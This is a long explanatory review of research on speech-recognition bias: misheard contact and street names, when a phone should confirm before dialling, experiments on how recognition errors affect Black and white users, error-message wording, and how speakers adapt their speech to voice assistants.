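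In the part of the study most like a contact list, the models still got about one request in four wrong. The researchers conclude that the models have trouble telling similar-sounding names apart. That may be true of some pairs, but Turk, Geary and Twin Peaks sound nothing alike. Another possibility is that the list influenced the models' output without restricting it, so they still produced words that weren't on it. A phone that allowed only its owner's contacts after "call" would avoid that kind of error. Counting how many wrong answers were other names from the list would show which explanation accounts for more of the errors.

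#### Where the taxi would have gone

To estimate the consequences, the researchers sent transcripts from Whisper-Base, a small version of the model, to Google Maps and measured the driving distance between the location it returned and the right street. The distance averaged 1.26 miles for people whose primary language was English and 2.4 miles for those with another primary language. At San Francisco taxi fares and traffic speeds, that comes to about $4 and five minutes for the first group, and $8 and ten minutes for the second.

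The distances leave out 212 recordings (9% of the total) for which Google Maps found no location, and six that would have sent the taxi more than 20 miles away, so the researchers consider the estimate conservative. However, the paper's estimate of 43,500 hours of delay a year, which multiplies 2,000 telephone bookings per weekday by five minutes, assumes that San Francisco's taxi companies use Whisper-Base and that no driver or dispatcher ever checks the address. Whisper-Base got only a little over half of the names right, while the largest Whisper model got about 73%, so the comparison between speakers is more useful than the total.

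#### Repairing the model with synthetic speech

The researchers then looked for a cheap way to improve Whisper-Base. They wanted recordings of the street names in many accents, but their speech generator, XTTS, replaced foreign accents with American or British ones whenever it generated English speech. For example, when it cloned a German speaker's voice, it preserved the voice's character but not the German accent.

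The team avoided this by using XTTS to generate sentences in another language that contained a street name, such as "Estoy en Washington" ("I'm on Washington" in Spanish). XTTS then pronounced "Washington" by Spanish rules. The team cut out the name, checked it by ear, and repeated the process in 16 languages. Further training on fewer than 1,000 such clips raised Whisper-Base's accuracy on real recordings by 116% for non-English primary speakers and 60% for multilingual ones. These are relative gains, so a 116% gain would raise an accuracy of 30% to about 65%. The paper's abstract instead gives "nearly 60%" as the gain for non-English primary speakers.

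The model seems to have learned the 29 names more than the accents. Clips in one language didn't particularly help people who spoke it, and Vietnamese speakers benefited although XTTS couldn't generate Vietnamese. When the researchers trained the model on different street names from those in the test, overall accuracy hardly changed. People with the worst results improved more than others, but this could be partly chance, since very low scores tend to rise on a second measurement.

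A taxi company can download a city's full list of streets and train one model for everybody. Contact lists are private and differ from phone to phone, so fixing name recognition the same way would require generating audio clips and retraining a model for each owner, and again whenever they added a contact. Storing a better pronunciation for each new contact would be simpler.

#### What carries over to contacts

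The street-name test shows that a speaker's background can affect how well a recogniser identifies the same short name. That should apply to contacts too, because a request to call someone gives the recogniser equally little context. The gap may differ in size, though, because callers know how to pronounce their friends' names, whereas some participants may never have said "Junipero Serra" before. A phone also has stronger ways of using a contact list than adding a sentence to a prompt.

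The test used the same names for every speaker, but callers' address books differ, so a Vietnamese speaker in California may have both a less accurate recogniser and a harder list of names. The study also compared people by language, not race. Its public dataset combines 47 of the original speakers with 45 new ones. Only three of these 92 people are Black, so the dataset offers almost no evidence about speakers of African American English.

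If a voice assistant calls Neil instead of Niamh, the caller is no closer to reaching her than if it had called anyone else, whereas a taxi that arrives one street away is nearly in the right place. The caller's best protection is a chance to stop the call before it rings.

### When a phone should ask before dialling

Asking "Call Neil?" before dialling prevents some wrong calls but delays every right one. Let p be the chance that the assistant's best match is wrong, C the trouble caused by ringing the wrong person, and A the trouble caused by asking. A caller whose request fails also has to try again, which adds trouble R whether they discover the mistake from the question or from the person who answers.

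If the phone dials at once, the average cost of mistakes is p(C + R). If it asks and the caller catches every mistake, the cost is A + pR. Asking is better when

p(C + R) > A + pR

The retry cost pR appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves

pC > A, or p > A / C

The phone should therefore ask when the chance of a wrong call, multiplied by how bad that call would be, exceeds the annoyance of being asked. If a question is as annoying as a three-second wait and an ordinary wrong call is as bad as losing a minute, the phone should ask whenever the chance of error is above 3/60, or 5%. If the likely match is the caller's manager and it's midnight, a wrong call might be as bad as losing ten minutes, and the threshold drops to 0.5%. If a wrong song wastes six seconds, the threshold is 50%, so a music app should rarely ask.

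Callers don't catch every mistake, particularly when driving. If they catch a share q of them, the phone should ask only when qpC > A. An announcement such as "Calling Neil", followed by a short pause, is less trouble than a question but probably catches fewer errors. The diary participant whose phone rang the wrong person wanted roughly this. The announcement depends on the caller recognising the name, and a phone that reads Niamh aloud as "NEE-am" may lead the caller to cancel a correct call.

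Asking the user a question can also make their answer easier to recognise. McGraw and colleagues give the example "Do you mean John Smith or John Snow?" In their test, narrowing the choice from 50 boosted names to two reduced the word error rate from 17.7% to 12.8%.

The hardest part is estimating p. A phone might calculate it from the recogniser's scores, but in the invented example Neil scores about 40 times higher than Niamh. If the phone compares only the names in the contact list, it will estimate the chance of error at about 2.4%, below the 5% threshold, and call Neil without asking. The poor match between "neev" and the spelling of Niamh causes both the wrong choice and the low estimate of error.

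Suppose an assistant asks users to confirm a contact only when its error rate is above 5%. If it picks the wrong contact 2% of the time overall but 10% of the time for people with a certain accent, a rule based on the average will skip the question for everybody, including the people who should get it. Asking them every time would prevent many wrong calls, but they would then take longer than other users to place each call. A phone could limit this delay by asking only about names that its owner has had to correct before.

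Setting such a rule well would require wrong-call rates for different groups of callers, and it isn't clear that anyone has published them. Google's papers on contacts measured word errors, Zhou and colleagues assessed transcripts of street names, and the diary study counted people who reported problems, but none of them counted wrong calls. The companies that run assistants could estimate the rates from their own records, if the records show when someone hangs up within seconds and immediately calls a different contact.

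## How misrecognition affects Black and white users: a controlled experiment

Speech recognisers misrecognise Black speakers more often than white speakers, so errors would burden Black users more even if everyone minded them equally. To find out whether the same error also does more harm to a Black user than to a white one, researchers have to give both groups the same number of errors. *Can Voice Assistants Be Microaggressors?* (Wenzel et al., 2023) did this by setting in advance which requests the assistant would get wrong.

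### Microaggressions from a machine

The paper defines racial microaggressions as "brief and commonplace daily verbal, behavioral, or environmental indignities" that slight people of colour, intentionally or not. A typical case is a white listener who keeps asking a Black speaker to repeat things. Each request may be innocent, but it can remind the speaker of a stereotype that people who talk like them are less intelligent. Psychologists call the resulting anxiety stereotype threat, and earlier research had linked it to self-consciousness and lower self-esteem.

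Wenzel et al. judge a microaggression by its effect on the person who receives it, so a device's error can count as one even though a device can't intend an insult. They expected a device to have such effects because people apply social habits to machines they know aren't alive. For example, people are polite to voice assistants, and in one experiment participants rated computer tutors with male voices as more competent than those with female voices. If "I didn't understand what you said" affects a Black user as it would coming from a white stranger, errors should make Black users more self-conscious and lower their self-esteem, without the same pattern in white users.

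Those effects can have other causes, since failing an exam can lower self-esteem too. The experiment could therefore show that errors hurt people in the way microaggressions do, but not that participants took the errors as racial slights. The questionnaires covered mood, self-image and opinions of the assistant, not what participants thought had caused the errors.

### Five wrong replies out of fourteen

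The researchers recruited 54 Black and 54 white people through Craigslist pages for Atlanta, Chicago, Houston, New York and Washington, DC. All used voice technology at least several times a week, and their average age was about 26. Unlike the diary participants, they could take part without believing that their speech caused errors. They thought they were helping to evaluate a new assistant that was ready for the market.

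The assistant was really a researcher on a Zoom call, with the camera off, who played prepared replies in a computer-generated woman's voice. Each participant made 14 requests, including three to warm up. The researchers randomly assigned participants to get either five wrong replies (35.7%) or one (7.1%), which made four groups of 27 when divided by race.

| Request | Version with five errors | Version with one error |
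|---|---|---|
| The weather | "Um, I didn't quite get that" | Gives the forecast |
| Restaurants for lunch | "I didn't understand what you said" | Makes the same error |
| "Hello" by Lionel Richie | Plays "Hello" by Adele | Plays the right song |
| Winner of a 2021 Grammy | "I don't understand what you are saying" | Names the winner |
| A 30-second timer | Starts a 13-second timer | Starts a 30-second timer |

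The script determined the errors, so a participant's accent or microphone couldn't affect how many they got. The diary study could not separate how often people were misheard from how strongly they reacted. The experiment still relied on self-reports, but participants answered standard questions about how they felt at that moment and didn't have to connect their feelings to race.

The experiment's error rates don't match what either group meets in daily life. Wenzel et al. based the higher rate, 35.7% of requests, on the 35% of words that recognisers got wrong for Black speakers in the 2020 test of five companies. If a recogniser got 35% of words wrong at random, about 88% of five-word requests would contain an error. But real errors cluster, and many don't spoil a request, so the true failure rate could be higher or lower than 35.7%. The researchers deliberately set the lower rate below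 what white Americans usually experience, but kept one error because pilot participants had doubted that a flawless assistant was real.

### What the errors changed

After the last request, participants rated how strongly they felt each of 60 emotions. They also responded to nine statements about self-consciousness, such as "Right now I am concerned about the way I present myself", and ten about self-esteem. Another 16 statements measured collective self-esteem, meaning how people value the social groups they belong to. Finally, they rated the assistant.

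Black participants who got five errors were significantly more self-conscious than Black participants who got one. They also had less positive emotion, lower personal and collective self-esteem, and a lower opinion of the assistant. Wenzel et al. had also predicted more anxiety and other negative emotions, but don't list these in their summary of the findings.

White participants' answers differed little between the two versions on most measures. Errors did appear to lower their personal self-esteem, though the effect was significantly larger for Black participants. Carnegie Mellon University's *Researchers Seek to Reduce Harm to Multicultural Users of Voice Assistants* overstates the contrast when it describes white participants as not having this reaction at all.

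The ratings of the assistant show the size of the difference.

| Average rating (standard deviation) | One error | Five errors | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black participants | 5.30 (0.48) | 4.46 (1.14) | −0.84 |
| White participants | 4.77 (0.94) | 5.06 (0.68) | +0.29 |

The difference was statistically significant among Black participants (t(52) = 3.51, p < 0.01) but not among white participants (t(52) = 1.30, p = 0.20). The paper at one point labels the white participants' figures "self-consciousness", apparently by mistake, since it later discusses them as ratings of the technology.

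A gap of 0.84 points is nearly one standard deviation, a large effect. The researchers had planned for an effect of 0.69 standard deviations, based on earlier studies of microaggressions. With only 27 people per group, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4 to 1.3 points. Opinions also varied much more among Black participants who got five errors than among those who got one, so some probably marked the assistant down heavily while others hardly minded.

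### The objection that nobody likes being misheard

Black participants rated the error-prone assistant 0.84 points lower, while white participants rated it slightly higher. If the results only reflected how foolish or annoyed anyone might feel when a machine keeps failing to understand them, white participants should have rated it lower too. A small study can miss a real effect, so this doesn't prove that errors left white participants' opinion unchanged, but the figures are hard to reconcile with a true drop of more than about 0.16 points among white users. General annoyance is a more plausible explanation for the results on personal self-esteem, which seems to have fallen in both groups, though to different degrees.

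Wenzel et al. measured how engaged participants were in the task. The number of errors did not affect Black and white participants' engagement differently, so Black participants were not simply more absorbed.

Testing six independent outcomes at the usual 5% threshold gives a 26% chance of at least one false positive. But five of the six predicted effects appeared, and the result for Black participants' ratings would remain significant under a threshold six times stricter. The five results aren't five separate confirmations, because someone in a low mood is likely to rate both themselves and the assistant lower.

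### Whether expecting errors explains the difference

Among participants who got one error, Black participants rated the assistant 0.53 points higher than white participants did. Among those who got five, Black participants rated it 0.60 points lower. Nearly half of the difference in how the two groups reacted to the additional errors therefore comes from Black participants' higher ratings of the one-error version. Participants who were used to being misheard may have been pleasantly surprised by how well it worked.

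The researchers gave the questionnaires only after the requests, so they can't tell whether five errors lowered Black participants' ratings or an unusually good assistant raised them. The same uncertainty applies to self-esteem. A group with no assistant, or a questionnaire before the first request, would have provided a baseline.

Wenzel told Carnegie Mellon that Black people may be hurt more because they experience miscommunication more often, or experience more everyday racism, and these experiences build up. On this account, expecting to be misheard contributes to the harm. But the experiment can't separate the effects of past recognition errors from those of past racism. White users with accents that assistants often mishear would make a useful comparison. If they reacted as Black participants did, a history of recognition errors might be enough to explain the effect.

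The instructions may also have made the errors more hurtful. The researchers told participants that they had tested the system over Zoom and that it "accurately hears everything you say to it". Anyone who believed this had little except their own speech to blame for the errors. Both groups heard the same assurance, but it may have troubled people more if others had criticised their speech before. Telling half the participants that a poor connection might cause mistakes would test this. If the difference between Black and white participants were smaller in that half, this would suggest that much of the harm comes from people thinking their speech is at fault.

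Random assignment makes it likely that the errors caused the differences among Black participants. It can't show that race itself explains why white participants reacted differently, because the two groups may also have differed in income or education. The researchers chose people by race, not dialect, so the results don't show whether Black participants who speak African American English reacted more strongly than those who don't.

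The assistant's voice may have mattered too. The researchers chose one that sounded like a woman speaking white American English, as the default voices of popular assistants do. In *Is It Because I'm Black?*, Hayes, Carter and Sbrocco showed African Americans a video of an experimenter committing a microaggression against a Black participant. Viewers found the exchange more offensive when a white or Hispanic actor played the experimenter than when a Black actor did. Wenzel et al. suggest repeating their experiment with assistants that sound Black.

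Participants also had to move on after an error, which real users rarely do. Repeating the request might have solved the problem or made it more upsetting. The researchers did not check whether participants believed the assistant was real. They had started a follow-up study with diaries and usage logs from people's own devices. All the requests in the experiment were low-stakes. *A Cross Community Agenda for Speech AI* (2026) calls for research on whether similar errors affect people differently in medical records, workplace communication and casual texting.

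### Hearing the same request in another voice

In *From Seeing it to Experiencing it*, Bokkahalli Satish, Teleki and colleagues (2026) show experimentally how readily people see bias in an assistant's replies. They used voice conversion, which changes a speaker's accent and apparent gender but keeps their words. Twenty-four people spoke requests aloud and judged the replies to their own voice and to converted versions of it. Another 19 judged recordings of exchanges between the assistant and somebody else.

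The researchers chose the replies beforehand and assigned them at random, so a participant's voice had no influence on the answer they got. Some participants still thought their voice had mattered. One wrote that the system "responds better to male voices", and another thought it had been gentler because their voice sounded more feminine. Such suspicions may well be right in daily life, where recognisers handle some voices worse. But a person can't tell from a few replies whether their voice made the difference, and will probably judge by what they already expect.

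People who took part in the exchanges held the AI less responsible for what happened than observers did (average scores of 2.40 and 3.31). This fits the finding that users sometimes blame themselves for errors, but the study didn't measure self-blame. The two groups were also small and came from separate studies.

The researchers also report that voice conversion increased trust in harmless replies. Average trust was 3.51 among people who heard their requests in a converted voice and 3.06 among observers. Observers never spoke to the assistant, so taking part may have raised trust regardless of the voice. But people who heard the converted voice rated one worrying reply, about housing, as less acceptable than observers did, with averages of 1.17 and 3.44. That result comes from an exploratory analysis of separate topics, and an average of 1.17 could come from as few as six ratings.

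None of the six accents in the study was African American English, and all the participants spoke English as their first language. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how people interpret a reply than of whether errors hurt Black users more.

### When other people see the errors

A badly transcribed message can embarrass its sender in front of its readers. Kadoma, Shrivastava and Naaman (2026), in *Lost in Transcription*, tested a similar situation with subtitles. They took one-minute clips of four talks by South Asian men and used AI to give each speaker either an American or an Indian accent. Each of 207 American viewers watched one clip with accurate subtitles and one with errors taken from Google Meet's automatic transcripts.

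| Average rating of the speaker (out of 5) | Accurate subtitles | Subtitles with errors |
|---|---|---|
| Indian accent | 3.98 | 3.48 |
| American accent | 3.88 | 3.43 |

Errors lowered speakers' ratings by about half a point with either accent, although the speakers had not made them. The researchers had predicted lower ratings for the Indian accent but found no significant difference. An audience may therefore penalise speakers equally for the same errors, even if the speakers would not feel equally hurt by them. But people whose accents cause more errors would be penalised more often. All the speakers looked South Asian, so the experiment can't show whether viewers would treat Black and white speakers alike.

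### What users wanted the assistant to say

If errors damage people's self-esteem, a better reply from the voice assistant might limit the damage while engineers work on the errors. Wenzel and Kaufman asked the 16 people they interviewed in Pittsburgh to write messages they would like to receive after a failure. Each wrote four affirming messages, meaning warm or culturally familiar ones, and two of any kind. Only one of the 16 described their culture as Black American, so the group's preferences may differ from those of the Black participants in the 2023 experiment.

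#### Blame redirection

With blame redirection, the assistant makes clear that it is at fault. "I don't understand what you are saying" can suggest that the user spoke badly. One participant preferred "I might have misheard you", followed by the assistant's best guesses at the request. This wording may matter to people who already doubt their speech. Another participant tried to add Indian spices to an online shopping cart using both their English and Hindi names. When neither worked, he suggested he might need "accent training".

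Wenzel et al. also proposed that an assistant could tell users that its training recordings lacked racial diversity. This would give users a plausible reason not to blame themselves, but the assistant usually can't identify why a particular request failed. It would have to guess the user's race or give everyone the same explanation, including people whose requests failed because of background noise.

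An assistant also has to detect an error before it can apologise. In the 2023 experiment, it played Adele and set the 13-second timer with no sign that anything was wrong, so better wording could have helped with only three of the five errors. The other two would have needed a check before the assistant acted, or a way for the user to correct it afterwards.

#### Shorter questions and affirmations

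In open-ended answers, participants mostly asked for practical help. If the assistant missed only the time of a reminder, some wanted it to ask for the time rather than make them repeat the whole request. Others suggested that it offer two options, such as 10 a.m. or 10 p.m. Offering options can improve recognition as well as how users feel, as it did with contact names. One man who mixes languages wanted the assistant to offer to switch to his regional language.

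Affirming messages are meant to make the user feel valued. A participant who often asks for music wrote one that began "Your taste in music is amazing" and then admitted that the assistant couldn't find the song. Another compared the assistant's failure to a mistake by the cricketer Sachin Tendulkar. A third warned that praising someone's character, which is common in the United States, can sound odd to Koreans, who are more likely to praise what a person has done.

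Wenzel and Kaufman advise against praising the part of a user's identity that a recognition error has threatened. Psychological research suggests that such praise can remind people of an ideal they feel they have just failed to meet. Praising a user's heritage after mishearing their accent may therefore make things worse. Some participants also thought that comments about their heritage would invade their privacy. A compliment about music is safer, though it still requires the company to track what the user likes.

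Affirming messages made some participants uneasy. One found messages that are too positive and personal "very agitating". The participant who had written the compliment about music thought it would be strange for a corporation to say "we hear you, but we don't understand you". Wenzel and Kaufman recommend using affirmations only occasionally and subtly, because research suggests they work best when people don't notice them. But people can't object to a message if they don't realise it is meant to change how they feel, so a company would have good reason to tell users about it first.

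#### Whether the wording works

The 2024 study did not test how any of the messages affected users. Wenzel and Kaufman call for an experiment comparing them with ordinary error messages before any company adopts them. Carnegie Mellon reported that Wenzel was testing some affirmations in a follow-up study.

Earlier research partly supports this idea. Wenzel et al. describe a 2021 experiment by Cuadra and colleagues in which users responded more positively when an assistant said it seemed to have made a mistake than when it said "Sorry, I didn't get that". About 20% of participants spoke English as a second language, but the researchers did not analyse the results by race. The finding is also about how people respond to the assistant, and a user can like an assistant that admits a mistake but still feel self-conscious about being misheard.

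Researchers could use the method of the 2023 experiment to test blame redirection directly, by giving everyone the same five errors, varying only the wording of the replies, and measuring self-esteem and self-consciousness afterwards. The effect may be limited, because the people Liang and Wassink surveyed often felt inadequate even though they already knew that the technology wasn't designed for them.

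Participants in the voice-conversion study also objected to the wording of error messages. The assistant sometimes asked the speaker to repeat a request in English, although participants understood the request easily. One participant called this "very rude" and said the assistant should have answered what it thought it had heard and asked for clarification. That would be more polite and give the user something specific to correct.

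### When kind words replace better recognition

A company can rewrite an error message much faster than it can collect speech from thousands of people and retrain a recogniser. If the new wording raises satisfaction, managers may conclude that the problem is less urgent. Users who feel better about errors may also complain less, even though the assistant still gets their requests wrong. A company could guard against this by reporting how often the assistant completes requests correctly for different groups, separately from how satisfied those groups are.

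Wenzel and Kaufman urge companies to add more proper nouns to their databases, and don't present their messages as a substitute for accurate recognition. Wenzel told Carnegie Mellon that the ultimate solution is to remove the bias. Carnegie Mellon describes adding names as a simple step, but an assistant can still mistake a listed name for a more common one, as when Niamh was recognised as Neil.

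Better wording can't undo most of the practical harm that Wenzel and Kaufman's participants described. The researchers acknowledge that an affirmation can't prevent a car crash. One man missed important meetings because his assistant had entered them wrongly in his calendar, and other people blamed him. An apology from the assistant wouldn't have changed their minds, so he went back to a paper journal. A woman whose navigation system couldn't understand her ended up driving without knowing where she was going.

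## How people change their speech for a device

Users can't retrain a recogniser or rewrite its error messages, but they can change how they talk, and 93% of the diary participants said they had. Linguists call this speech accommodation, which means changing one's pronunciation, pace, words or grammar to suit the listener. People do it with each other all the time, often without noticing. With a device, how much of a burden it is depends on what they have to change and whether the device adapts to them.

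### Adapting to a person and to a machine

Two people in conversation tend to become more alike in their words, speed and intonation. *Will AI shape the way we speak?* (2025) links this to rapport and cooperation, and notes that people also pick up the vocabulary and pace of machines. People also speak more clearly when a listener seems to have trouble. According to *A model of rational interlocutors* (2026), people raise their pitch for both babies and pets, but they exaggerate the differences between vowels for babies and foreigners, not for pets. They seem to speak more clearly when they think it will help.

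Halcyon Lawrence, a professor of technical communication from Trinidad and Tobago, argued that devices, unlike people, don't adapt to the speaker in return. Her essay "Siri Disciplines" appeared in 2021, according to Illinois Tech Magazine. Slowing down and enunciating helped people understand her accent but rarely worked as well with machines, according to *Remembering Professor Halcyon Lawrence*, a tribute by her editor. Prinos, Patwari and Power (2024), in *Speaking of accent*, describe a navigation system that understood her only when she imitated a white American accent.

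Someone who spends an hour with a Trinidadian speaker will usually find the accent easier to understand by the end, so the speaker can make less effort. Prinos and colleagues call this skill listening fluency, and argue that an accent depends on the listener as well as the speaker. In 22 papers from 2022 on speech technology and accent, they found almost no discussion of the listener's role. A recogniser doesn't normally learn an accent during a conversation, so its user has to make the same effort again the next day.

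In Scientific American's *Speech Recognition Tech Is Yet Another Example of Bias*, Lawrence said that "I don't get to negotiate with these devices" without adapting. The article's Puerto Rican writer had to pronounce her own name "Claw-dee-ah" instead of "Clow-dia" for Siri to recognise it, and she stopped using Siri. She distinguishes code-switching, which people may choose to do for an audience, from assimilation, which they must do for a device to understand them.

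In her essay, Lawrence wrote that "to impose an accent upon another is violent". "Violent" is a strong word for a navigation system's failure, but her point about choice doesn't depend on it. Her argument would be weaker if devices learned from their users. Google's Assistant can learn how to pronounce a contact's name, but so far that option covers only single names, not a whole accent.

Adapting can also feel like an achievement. In *Linguistic Exchange with Voice Assistants as a Practical Problem*, a Turkish speaker describes pronouncing a Turkish contact's name as a German would so that Siri would place the call, and feeling proud when it worked.

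### Slower and flatter speech

In *African American English speakers’ pitch variation and rate adjustments*, Cohn and Mengesha (2024), with Lahav and Heldreth, their co-authors at Google, recorded 19 people to find out what speakers actually change. The participants identified as Black or African American and had all had problems with voice technology. They made similar requests, such as asking for the weather, while imagining three listeners: a voice assistant, a friend or relative, and a stranger.

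AIP Publishing gives a total of 153 recordings, or 51 for each listener. Because 153 doesn't divide evenly among 19 people, it is probably the number per person, which would make about 2,900 in all.

Participants spoke more slowly and varied their pitch less when addressing the imagined assistant than when addressing either imagined human. Cohn called the differences "really dramatic" in a podcast interview, Across Acoustics' *Why don't speech recognition systems understand African American English?*, but gave no figures there. The comparison with an imagined stranger makes the result more useful, because people might speak carefully to anyone they don't know, and participants adjusted their speech further for the assistant.

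The study found no link between the changes and how often participants said that devices misunderstood them. But it had little chance of detecting one, because most participants said this happened most or all of the time.

The researchers measured only speed and pitch, so they don't yet know whether speakers dropped features of AAE. Cohn said in the interview that the team was still working on those features. Flatter pitch might remove part of the dialect, since intonation helps distinguish one variety from another. The linguist Nicole Holliday studied 29 students who spoke AAE and found that their intonation varied with the person they were talking to. However, Cohn's earlier research, mostly on mainstream varieties, also found that people spoke more slowly and monotonously to a Siri voice. She thinks people may be imitating the flat voices they associate with computers.

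The wording of the requests may also have contributed to the change in speed. Cohn's example for the assistant was "get weather in LA on Thursday", while her example for a relative contained "what's the weather gonna be like". People say "gonna be like" quickly, though the recorded requests may not have differed in this way. Imagined listeners never reply, which kept real recognition errors out of the experiment but means the recordings can't show what people do after an error, or whether speaking slowly and flatly helps.

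### Black older adults and a Google Home

In *It's Kind of Like Code-Switching*, Harrington, Garg and colleagues (2022) observed 30 Black older adults using a real device. The participants, 25 of them women, came from lower-income neighbourhoods in Chicago and Detroit. More than half had never used a smart speaker.

For five days, participants wrote down health questions that they might ask a website or a voice assistant. The researchers then interviewed them about their diaries and their preferred sources of information. Finally, each participant used a Google Home speaker to look for health information in a series of scenarios, making 12 or 13 requests on average.

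Some participants compared talking to the device with the code-switching they had done for decades among people. One said "we do it all the time", depending on who is listening. These participants described avoiding "gonna" and "wanna", which are common in most varieties of English, and "fixin", which is more closely tied to AAE. Others described using less inflection, which is consistent with the flatter pitch in the 2024 recordings. Before trying the device, some had assumed they would need to speak something closer to standard English.

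Phrasing questions for the device took planning. One participant would have had to write questions down first and couldn't ask anything on "the spur of the moment". Another wanted an answer straight away and said that working out how to ask was "defeating my purpose". Some gave up on a question and asked about something else. The most common health topics were managing a chronic illness and taking medication, so an abandoned question could matter more than a failed song request.

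Many of the failures had little to do with dialect. All but two participants had trouble with the phrase that wakes the device, often saying just "Google" or "Hi Google" instead of "Hey Google". The device also interrupted people. One person got no useful answer to "how do I find if I'm diabetic" but got one to "what do I do if I'm diabetic".

Harrington and colleagues argue that cultural background explains more of the breakdowns than inexperience does. But they had no comparison group, and their examples of failed requests contain little African American English, so their evidence is stronger on how participants felt they had to speak than on why the device failed. The researchers also think participants might not have discussed code-switching this way with interviewers who didn't share their background.

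### Effort and giving up in four communities

Liang and Wassink asked a much larger group what they do when recognition fails, using interviews and an online survey between July 2023 and August 2025. Of the 494 people they recruited, 215 had the right background and gave nearly complete answers. The sample included the mostly Black Atlanta group, Black and French Creole speakers on the Gulf Coast, a mainly Caribbean and Hispanic group in Miami Beach, and a mostly Native American group in Tucson.

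| Response to a failure | Atlanta (86) | Gulf Coast (61) | Miami Beach (43) | Tucson (25) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the request | 87% | 75% | 84% | 84% |
| Slow down | not asked | 69% | 72% | 76% |
| Speak louder | not asked | 59% | 84% | 88% |
| Enunciate more | not asked | 48% | 84% | 84% |
| Change words or phrases | not asked | 54% | 60% | 72% |
| Imitate the assistant | 16% | 26% | 47% | 28% |
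| Do the task by hand | not asked | 59% | 77% | 80% |
| Stop using the technology | 48% | 36% | 56% | 80% |

Anyone might respond in most of these ways. Changing a word could mean giving up slang or rephrasing an unclear request. The Atlanta survey mentioned code-switching, but in the same answer option as any other change in speech.

One participant on the Gulf Coast spoke slowly and deliberately, as if "talking to a foreigner", which describes ordinary clear speech. Another said "I put on my white voice" for Siri when they wanted an immediate result, which suggests a change of dialect or accent. An Atlanta participant who had learned to adjust their dialect wrote, "I wish I could just speak normally".

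Liang and Wassink call this effort invisible labour, which includes repeating requests, monitoring one's speech and controlling one's irritation. A participant in Tucson reported thinking far more about how they talked than in daily life, much as the older adults in Chicago and Detroit had to plan their questions. The paper also cites research suggesting that switching dialects takes extra mental effort for people who use separate dialects in separate settings, because they have to suppress the one that doesn't fit. Someone who only slows down wouldn't have to make that extra effort.

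The emotional effects went beyond the frustration that dominated the diary study. One Atlanta participant felt "inadequate speaking my own first language", and another felt "embarrassed, sad, and defeated". Self-consciousness about their speech was ticked as a problem by 27% of participants, and the share was highest in Tucson (44%).

Almost half (107 of 215) said they stop using the technology when it fails. The paper treats this as stopping completely, but everyone in the sample reported using voice technology regularly, so many must have meant that they stopped for the moment, or gave up one product and kept another. Three-quarters were willing to give voice samples to improve recognition, and 63% would pay for a service that understood them better. One person willing to help added that they should be paid for it.

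Gulf Coast participants expressed the most self-blame, according to the researchers, and were the least likely to say they stopped. This fits the idea that self-blame keeps people adapting, but the evidence is weak because recruitment also differed between sites. For example, the team found some Atlanta participants at a conference of Black engineers and Miami Beach participants at a university.

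### Does everyone talk this way to machines?

These studies may describe how people of every background talk to computers, and *Children and adults produce distinct technology- and human-directed speech* (Cohn, Barreda and colleagues, 2024) provides good evidence that they do. In the experiment, 117 adults and children in the United States said sentences to an Amazon Echo and to a human experimenter. The Echo and the experimenter followed the same script and made the same staged errors, in about one reply in six.

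Participants took longer to say their sentences and used a higher pitch with the Echo. They took longer even when it had just recognised their speech correctly. A voice can be high on average and still vary little, so the higher pitch is consistent with the flatter speech in the AAE recordings. Cohn and colleagues also cite studies in which people spoke louder and more slowly to voice assistants in English and German and to a robot in Swedish.

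The children, aged 7 to 12, raised their pitch more than the adults did, especially after an error. The researchers attribute this to experience, since recognisers misunderstand children more often. If they are right, speakers of AAE may also make a common adjustment more strongly than other speakers do. The study can't establish that experience is the cause, because children differ from adults in many other ways.

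Slower, louder or more careful speech isn't enough to show that someone has given up their dialect. Better evidence would come from recording speakers of African American English and of mainstream English from the same town making requests in their own words to a working assistant, a friend and a stranger. Researchers could then count dialect features per word, as the 2020 test of five companies' speech recognition systems did.

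Grammar would be better evidence of a change in dialect than word endings. Anyone speaking carefully is likely to say "test" instead of "tes'", but speaking slowly doesn't add an "is" to "She happy" or remove the habitual "be" from "he be working". If speakers of African American English used these forms with a friend but not with the assistant, they would be changing their dialect. Comparing this with how they speak to a stranger would show how much of the change was ordinary formality.

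A further test would be to give speakers an assistant that recognises AAE well. If they returned to their usual grammar after a few successful requests, this would suggest that they had avoided it because they expected the assistant to fail. If they didn't, habit or a sense that commands should be formal would be a likelier explanation.

### What usage data leave out

Accommodation also makes recognition failures harder for developers to see. When a user switches to mainstream English before speaking, the device records a successful request but not how the person would have said it to a friend.

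An assistant's overall failure rate can be misleading when people adapt their speech to it. Suppose, with invented figures, that an assistant fails on 40% of requests in a group's everyday speech but 10% of requests in adapted speech. If the group adapts 80% of the time, the overall failure rate is 16%.

| Situation | Failure rate in everyday speech | Share of requests adapted | Failure rate in the log |
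|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 40% | 80% | 16% |
| After a better recogniser | 20% | 80% | 12% |
| After users stop adapting | 20% | 0% | 20% |

At first, the logged failure rate is 16% (0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 40%), less than half the 40% rate for everyday speech. Engineers then halve the everyday rate to 20%, but the logged rate falls only four points, to 12%. When users notice the improvement and go back to talking normally, the logged rate rises to 20%. A manager who looked only at the log would wrongly conclude that the recogniser had got worse.

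Some failures can also be hard to spot in device logs when people don't adapt their speech. In the Google Home study, one participant asked, "I'm a borderline diabetic, is there any information on preventions for diabetes?" The device cut the question off after "information" and replied with general facts about glucose intolerance. Its log contained only the shortened question, which reads like a complete request. Harrington and colleagues found the error by comparing the log with their own recordings.

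Developers can recover some of what is missing by looking at failed requests that users then reword. Apple Music already trains its typed search on pairs of failed and reworded searches. A company could compare how often different groups of volunteers have to reword their requests. This wouldn't catch people who adapt their speech in advance, and a user who drops a health question and asks for music instead may appear to have changed their mind. To find those cases, developers would have to ask people what they had wanted to say.

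Companies may neglect some speakers for commercial reasons as well as for lack of data, and better logs wouldn't change a commercial decision. Prinos and colleagues cite an account in which an Apple product manager said in 2015 that the company wasn't working on recognition for African American speakers because its products were for "the premium market".

People who refuse to adapt are especially hard to find in usage data. In *It's not a representation of me* (2025), a study of accents and synthetic voices, ten participants resisted changing their voice or accent for others. Lawrence told Scientific American, "I'm not switching, I'm not doing it." If someone like her stops using an assistant, her failed requests stop appearing in the log, and the assistant's average success rate goes up.
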